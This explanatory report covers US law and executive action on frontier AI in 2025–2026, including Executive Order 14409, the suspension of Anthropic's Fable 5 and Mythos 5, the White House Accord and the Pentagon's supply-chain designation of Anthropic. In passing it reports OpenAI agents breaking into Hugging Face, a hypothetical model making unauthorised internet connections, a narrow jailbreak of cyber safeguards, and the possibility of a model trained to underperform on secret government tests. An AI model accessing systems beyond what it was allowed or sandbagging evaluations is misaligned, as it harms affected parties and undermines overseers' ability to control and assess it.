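Congress can pre-empt state law by passing a federal statute that displaces it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

President Trump then tried to discourage state laws on his own. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order could not override SB 53, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and the law took effect three weeks later. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states not to act either.

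The usual argument for pre-emption is that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and let the largest states set the rules for the rest of the country. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, which is a fair description of state AI laws in general but fits the California, New York and Illinois laws less well, because those three share most of their definitions. They also allow for a federal replacement. California and New York can accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois can do so if the federal rules also require comparable audits.

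A week after the elections of 3 November 2026, the three laws still stood, and *Trust but Verify* described the federal government as still working on the same questions. Any pre-emption bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since 2010, so pre-emption will probably require a bargain in which Congress replaces state duties with federal ones. Several pending bills propose such duties. Wiener would accept SB 53 as the national standard, while Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that Congress would set a weak rule and stop the states from improving on it.

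### The FTC and existing consumer law

Federal law already bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate developers without a new statute. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

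To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. If Larkfield advertises that Heron never leaves authorised systems, but Heron has done so in the company's own tests, the case is fairly easy. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. A dangerous launch could meet that test even if Larkfield never lied, but nobody knows how a court would apply it to a frontier model.

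The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. It can impose long-lasting orders and seek fines if the company breaks them. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction when it believes a company is violating the law or is about to, so in principle it could stop a release. A 2023 FTC settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the agency alleged that the chain's system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters.

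The current FTC seems unlikely to use these powers on a frontier model. In December 2025, citing the administration's AI policy, it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. The documents the FTC obtains in its investigation may matter more than any order that follows.

### Suing a developer for harm

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. New York's act explicitly creates no private right to sue over violations, and only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's civil penalties, but both laws leave existing remedies in place. A victim therefore needs an ordinary claim, usually for negligence or a defective product.

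If an anonymous customer uses Heron to shut down a hospital network and a patient dies, the family can win a negligence claim against Larkfield only by proving that it owed the patient a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this caused the death. Larkfield will argue that the attacker caused the death. Courts often hesitate to hold one party responsible for another's crime, though they are more willing when the crime was foreseeable. Larkfield can also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a similar open-weight model, which becomes a stronger argument about six months after Heron's launch. If the hospital sues too, it has an additional problem, because many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

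In a claim over a defective design, the family typically has to show that a safer design, such as one with a stricter classifier, was feasible and would have prevented the harm. A court must first accept that Heron is a product, which is not obvious for software that customers use over the internet.

Disclosure laws could help the family. If Larkfield's launch report warned that Heron could attack hospitals, the company can hardly call the attack unforeseeable. The family could also cite any breach of the company's framework as evidence of carelessness. Larkfield therefore has one more reason to write both documents vaguely.

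Even moderate uncertainty about whether these claims would succeed weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, another month of testing lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by two percentage points, and Larkfield can pay at most $5 billion. If the victims would win only half the time, the extra month saves Larkfield 2% × ½ × $5 billion, or $50 million, in expected damages. That is less than the $80 million that waiting costs Larkfield even when every rival waits too.

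American courts have decided few cases about what chatbots say, and the early results have differed. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show negligence or damage.

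Two days later, a federal judge in Florida let most of a case against Character.AI go ahead. Megan Garcia had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let claims continue against Google, which Garcia accused of helping to develop the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

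In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. If a court accepts the parents' theory, a jury could judge whether a developer tested a model for long enough before launch, which none of the three state laws provides for.

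## What can the US executive do without a new law?

Even without a law that lets officials block a launch, the president can ask developers to cooperate, and his agencies can use powers that Congress gave them for other purposes. In June 2026 the Trump administration did both within ten days.

### Executive Order 14409

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can impose duties on companies only if a statute allows it. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about protecting computer systems from attackers who use AI, but one section covers new models.

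That section gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order mentions only cyber skills, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

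The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The 30 days come before the partner release, which may itself be well before the public launch. If Larkfield plans to give Heron to forty security firms on 1 June, it can give officials access from 2 May. The order also asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate, so officials might add some organisations that Larkfield would not have included in the early release.

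Larkfield does not have to take part. The order also rules out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves all the powers agencies have under existing law. The order creates no rights a company can enforce in court, so Larkfield could not use it to sue if officials kept Heron for 45 days.

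The White House withdrew an earlier draft of the order on 21 May, the day Trump was due to sign it, and did not confirm reports of lobbying by technology executives, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing*. That draft, described in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was also voluntary but would have given the government access up to 90 days before a wider release. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* says the cut to 30 days is probably an improvement, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. That seems right, since the lead in the industry changes hands so often.

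### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that US officials, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards before launch.

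At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was removing both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available.

The company and the government then held talks. After the government tested a new classifier, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

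### What law did the directive rest on?

Anthropic says the government cited "national security authorities". The main export-control statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president restrict exports of goods, software and technology on national security or foreign policy grounds. The Commerce Department usually does this by publishing rules that apply to everyone. It can also write to one company and require a licence for a particular product, as it did with Nvidia's best chips in August 2022, six weeks before it issued general rules. The directive to Anthropic seems to have worked similarly.

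Under the department's regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's staff, because a Canadian engineer who works on Fable 5 in San Francisco may learn how it is built.

The concept of an export fits customers less well, because they receive a model's answers and not its weights. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that its export rules generally did not cover the service of providing computing capacity over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered some weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

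Anthropic therefore had a plausible argument that the directive went further than the law allows, but it would have been difficult to make in court. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so the company would probably have had to show that the department had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Ignoring the directive while challenging it would have risked large fines, and prison for anyone who broke it wilfully. Anthropic complied, and no court appears to have ruled before the controls ended. It remains unclear how far this power extends, and the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same risks.

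### How a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic decided to cut off Americans too because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

Suppose Larkfield receives the same directive about Heron. It can block traffic from abroad within minutes, but that would not stop foreign nationals in the United States from using Heron. One of its customers is an American hospital chain with 10,000 employees. About one in fifteen people in the United States is not a citizen, so if the chain is typical, the directive would bar perhaps 650 of its employees from using Heron. Larkfield knows the chain's name and billing address but not its employees' nationalities, so it cannot tell whom to block. It has thousands of such customers, and export-control law can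 penalise a company even for an honest mistake.

Larkfield could ask users for their passports, but it could not build a reliable system for that in one evening. Some customers would also refuse to hand over their employees' documents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the episode, tells companies to evaluate whether they need nationality checks for users. A developer with these controls could keep serving Americans under a similar directive, which would make the directive less damaging and perhaps easier for a government to issue.

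It is unclear whether officials expected a complete shutdown, but neither possibility reflects well on the process. If they wanted one, a rule about foreigners let them achieve it without claiming the power to ban a product at home. If they did not, they accidentally took a widely used product away from Americans.

### How serious was the reported bypass?

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company says that this jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it worked in specific circumstances, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous skills.

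Anthropic says the demonstration found only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find flaws at that level without any bypass. It also argues that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a standard that recalls a model over a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

The government's position is harder to assess. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. But their actions show that they considered it serious enough to restrict a model three days after launch and to keep the restrictions until they had tested a new classifier.

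Anthropic's account is detailed, but the company had a lot of money at stake and was describing a report that outsiders could not read. Its most important claim is the comparison with GPT-5.5, because if other models could already do the same work, restricting Fable 5 protected nobody from it. But the comparison covers only what the demonstration achieved. Officials may have worried about what else someone could do with the same bypass in a model with stronger cyber skills than GPT-5.5, and they could not have settled that in one evening.

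The new classifier does not settle the dispute either. Anthropic might have added it because the weakness was real, or because adding it was the quickest way to get the models back. But the government accepted the classifier, which suggests that it objected to the safeguards and not to the public having the model at all. A less drastic response would have been to give Anthropic a few days to fix the problem while the model stayed online, though the bypass would have remained open during that time.

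Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this process did not meet that standard.

### The unpublished review framework

The White House met its own deadline for the voluntary framework, finishing the text by 1 August. It went through the text with companies on 4 August, but three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

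Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, models must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can access them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. The government encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes the tests more relevant to what customers will get but leaves less time to fix any problems.

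Even the companies that attended the meeting had to recall the final document from memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reports that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents, and that companies still had basic questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know when you're making a new" frontier model.

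There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If Larkfield knew which tasks the NSA would set, it could train Heron to do badly on them, and a list of the most worrying cyber skills might help attackers. These reasons do not justify hiding the rules on who must be invited, how long a review takes or who makes the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a capability or computing threshold, so that developers know whether the review covers them.

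Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list of records shows that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under the Act's exemptions for classified information and for information protected by a separate statute, and under a third that mainly covers internal deliberations. The third is an odd exemption to claim for a finished document that officials had already shown to companies.

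The framework does not seem to have been released since. Protect Democracy had also asked which legal authority the government was relying on and who the trusted partners were, so those answers remain secret too.

### Is it licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that vets models before launch can extract concessions from developers because it can hold up their revenue.

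The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for this view. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

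OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but for at least twelve days it accepted a limit that it openly disliked. This is good evidence that the request had force. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. The dates make this likely, but OpenAI also sells to the government and may have had other reasons to keep officials happy.

Suppose that after June, joining the review would delay Heron by a week. A month's delay costs Larkfield $400 million, so a week costs about $100 million. Suppose also that an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would cost $1 billion in refunds, lost sales and departing customers. Larkfield should then join if it thinks joining would lower the chance of a shutdown by more than ten percentage points. If its rivals also join and lose the same week, the delay costs Larkfield only about $20 million, so a reduction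 of two points is enough. Once a few companies join, it is therefore much easier for the others to agree.

But joining does not remove the risk. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5 before launch and still received the directive. The calculation also leaves out the government's other ways of rewarding or punishing a developer, including contracts, investigations and the antitrust waiver Anthropic has asked for. Larkfield would have to guess how officials might use each one.

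Just Security notes that a mandatory system would need the backing of an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. It predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose a system without that backing. This is a strong argument against formal licensing, but courts offer little protection against informal licensing. When a company agrees to a request, there may be no order for a judge to strike down, and few companies would sue over a request they had accepted.

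"Licensing" is still an imperfect description of the present arrangement. A developer can legally launch a covered model without anyone's approval, though none has publicly tested what happens if it does, and open-weight models are exempt. For a company that builds closed frontier models, the arrangement has much of the force of a licence but few of the protections that applicants for an ordinary licence usually have, such as being able to read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

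### Who does the testing?

A government that reviews models needs people who can test them. The main civilian testing unit is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI. Well before the order, it was evaluating unreleased frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its budget is about $10 million a year, and the director's post is vacant.

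Running the tests need not be expensive. AISI paid $85 for one attempt at a simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price the $10 million budget would buy more than 100,000 attempts. Staff are a bigger problem. If one specialist costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, the same budget would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for equipment. They would have to cover chemical and biological risks as well as cyber, for several developers that each release a new model every few months. Those developers also offer the same specialists higher salaries.

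The White House also seems to influence what the centre publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. The Gizmodo article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. If the centre finds a serious problem but cannot publish it, customers and state regulators must rely on what the developer discloses.

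Executive Order 14409 gives the main role to the NSA, which has far more money than the centre and some of the world's best experts on breaking into computers. The government's cyber testing is therefore stronger than one would expect from the centre's budget. But the NSA works in secret, and its expertise is of little use for assessing whether a model could deceive its developer or help someone design a biological virus.

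The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further weak points. A developer might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Federal systems that held sensitive details about the best models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

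### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The order deals with models before release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, interest grew in how developers control models that are still in training or used by their own staff. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company.

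Under the Accord, a company should have four layers of control: internal controls on its models, a team that monitors their safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews compliance. A later White House statement describes these layers in more detail. If Larkfield signed, its auditor might discover that the monitoring team had missed Heron's unauthorised internet connection and tell the board committee. But neither the auditor nor the government could use the Accord to make Larkfield stop using Heron.

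The Accord has no legal force, but it might still create some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public claim of compliance as deceptive. Enforcement would require an agency of the same administration to bring a case against a company that had agreed to the president's accord.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A month later the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. It will concentrate on foreign governments, organised criminals and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something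 called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), but the Hugging Face incident exposed a different problem.

The most concrete result so far is a timetable. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and the White House announced these dates afterwards, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
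|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

If the companies meet these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. That would be an achievement for a voluntary agreement if the auditors are allowed to examine enough. However, the December statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't mention publishing the auditors' findings or penalizing companies that miss a date.

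### Speed, secrecy and reversal

The executive branch is far faster than any legislature. Anthropic announced the shutdown on the day it received the directive, while the EU took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. If an intelligence agency learned that attackers were using Heron to shut down hospitals, the Commerce Department could get it taken offline that evening by sending a letter. No other part of the American government could reliably do that. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticisms, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

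The June directive is also the clearest case of an outsider overruling a frontier developer. Anthropic publicly disagreed but complied, at considerable cost. The Commerce Department had authority over the withdrawal of Fable 5 in the sense that it could get its decision carried out, whether or not a court would have found the directive lawful.

Officials can act this quickly partly because they don't have to explain themselves, which makes mistakes harder to catch. If the government misjudged the severity of the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic's staff were best placed to correct it, but they say they were given only verbal evidence. Requiring the government to give the developer written reasons within a day or two would slow it very little, and the government would not have to publish details that might help attackers.

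Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The government shut out Anthropic's models by directive but only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, which makes the difference look suspicious. But the difference may have an innocent explanation, because Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 when officials became worried, whereas OpenAI had shown them its plans before launch. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing the government's reasons. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Because the list of trusted partners is secret, voters might not find out if this happened.

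A more immediate complaint is that the framework's secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent when the White House previewed the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped edit the rules, while a company that has never seen them cannot plan a launch around them. The disadvantage may be small for now, because the framework is meant for the most capable closed models, but a start-up about to catch up would have to negotiate with officials whose criteria its competitors already knew.

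Executive action is also easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents influence over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He or a successor could revoke Executive Order 14409 just as quickly, or keep its framework and change who counts as a trusted partner without telling the public.

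## Who prevails when a government wants fewer limits?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because it apparently thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to remove two limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts under two similar statutes, winning in one and losing in the other.

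### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used a version called Claude Gov, which had looser terms than ordinary customers get. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a person deciding.

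In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

Dario Amodei argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. On weapons, Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he said AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

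### The break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second that it is indispensable.

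Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon sells cloud computing to the military and rents servers to Anthropic, so a literal reading of Hegseth's post would have forced it to choose between the two.

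Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

The Pentagon did its formal analysis after the announcement. Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designations on Tuesday, and Anthropic received them on Wednesday. Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract the same day and said he thought they were "very close".

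### Two statutes

A supply-chain risk is usually a supplier that might hide something harmful in its product, such as a foreign manufacturer that builds a backdoor into network equipment. Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. Challenges under the newer one go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring its challenges in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
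|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

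### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking and planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them by email, so it was not an adversary trying to subvert anything. She reasoned that if being stubborn about contract terms made a supplier an adversary, the statute would put almost no limit on the secretary.

The Pentagon's technical case also failed. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Each update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future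 model before delivering it. Lin replied that this was equally true of any AI supplier.

She also found procedural failures. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done it instead. The statute requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but they didn't discuss any such measures.

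Her most important finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

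Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government answered that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the same limits had been in force while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. She also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first. A short conversation could have corrected the government's mistake about how Claude works.

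Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and it leaves the government free to end its contracts lawfully.

### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case proceeded. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

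Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. According to a summary in the National Law Review, they held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. They read § 4713 as covering what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. They agreed that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under the narrower wording of § 3252.

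Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cited tasks that Claude's training had stopped it from doing for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

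The majority also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic entirely without reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It held that notifying Anthropic after the decision was enough because the government needed to act quickly. It found no retaliation, since the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had excluded the company only when the company refused a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson, appointed by the first President Bush, dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover only deceptive or subversive acts of the same kind. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

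The National Law Review commentary argues that, under the majority's reading, any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills could count as a supply-chain risk, because it could "deny" the government its product. That seems to follow from the holding as the commentary describes it, and such breadth is a good reason to prefer Henderson's reading.

### Why the courts disagreed

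The difference in wording explains much of the split, but the courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. A disagreement over a military contract might explain that exclusion, but not why the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

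The judges also drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence about motive. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic's public criticism, which suggested to the D.C. Circuit that the criticism was not the problem. Lin concluded from Michael's "very close" email that the Pentagon did not really believe Anthropic was dangerous. Hegseth's ultimatum helps the government, because he demanded that Anthropic sign a clause, not that it stop talking. But the posts three days later went far beyond what was needed to replace a supplier, and their language suggests that he and Trump wanted to make an example of the company.

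In practice, it matters whether a limit exists only in the contract or is also trained into the model. Suppose Larkfield sells its model Heron to the navy on the condition that nobody uses it to attack civilian power grids. If the ban exists only in the contract, an officer can order such an attack and Heron will help, perhaps without Larkfield finding out. If Larkfield has also trained Heron to refuse, the officer may not learn this until an operation is under way.

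Lin found that the two disputed limits in Claude Gov were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about what Anthropic could train into a model before delivery, which is compatible with Lin's finding. The Pentagon tests each model first, which should reveal an obvious refusal but might miss one that appears only in an unusual situation. The majority had therefore identified a real engineering problem, but there is little evidence that it had ever affected the military. The refusals described in Lin's ruling happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them.

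Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also contests the panel's reading of the statute's notice rules, its due process ruling and its finding on retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

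### Did the military stop using Claude?

The Pentagon did not stop using Claude at once. In his post, Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Claude in its campaign against Iran. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model than those in the dispute.

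The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, but government lawyers argued to Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished removing Claude by its deadline.

The California injunction did not lift the § 4713 designation. Military contractors must therefore keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, but they can use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can use it too. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. The National Law Review, for example, raises the question of whether a contractor can run its payroll with software that includes Claude. Some contractors may remove Claude altogether rather than risk a violation.

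### What Anthropic's rivals agreed to

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems by late February. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Trump's post.

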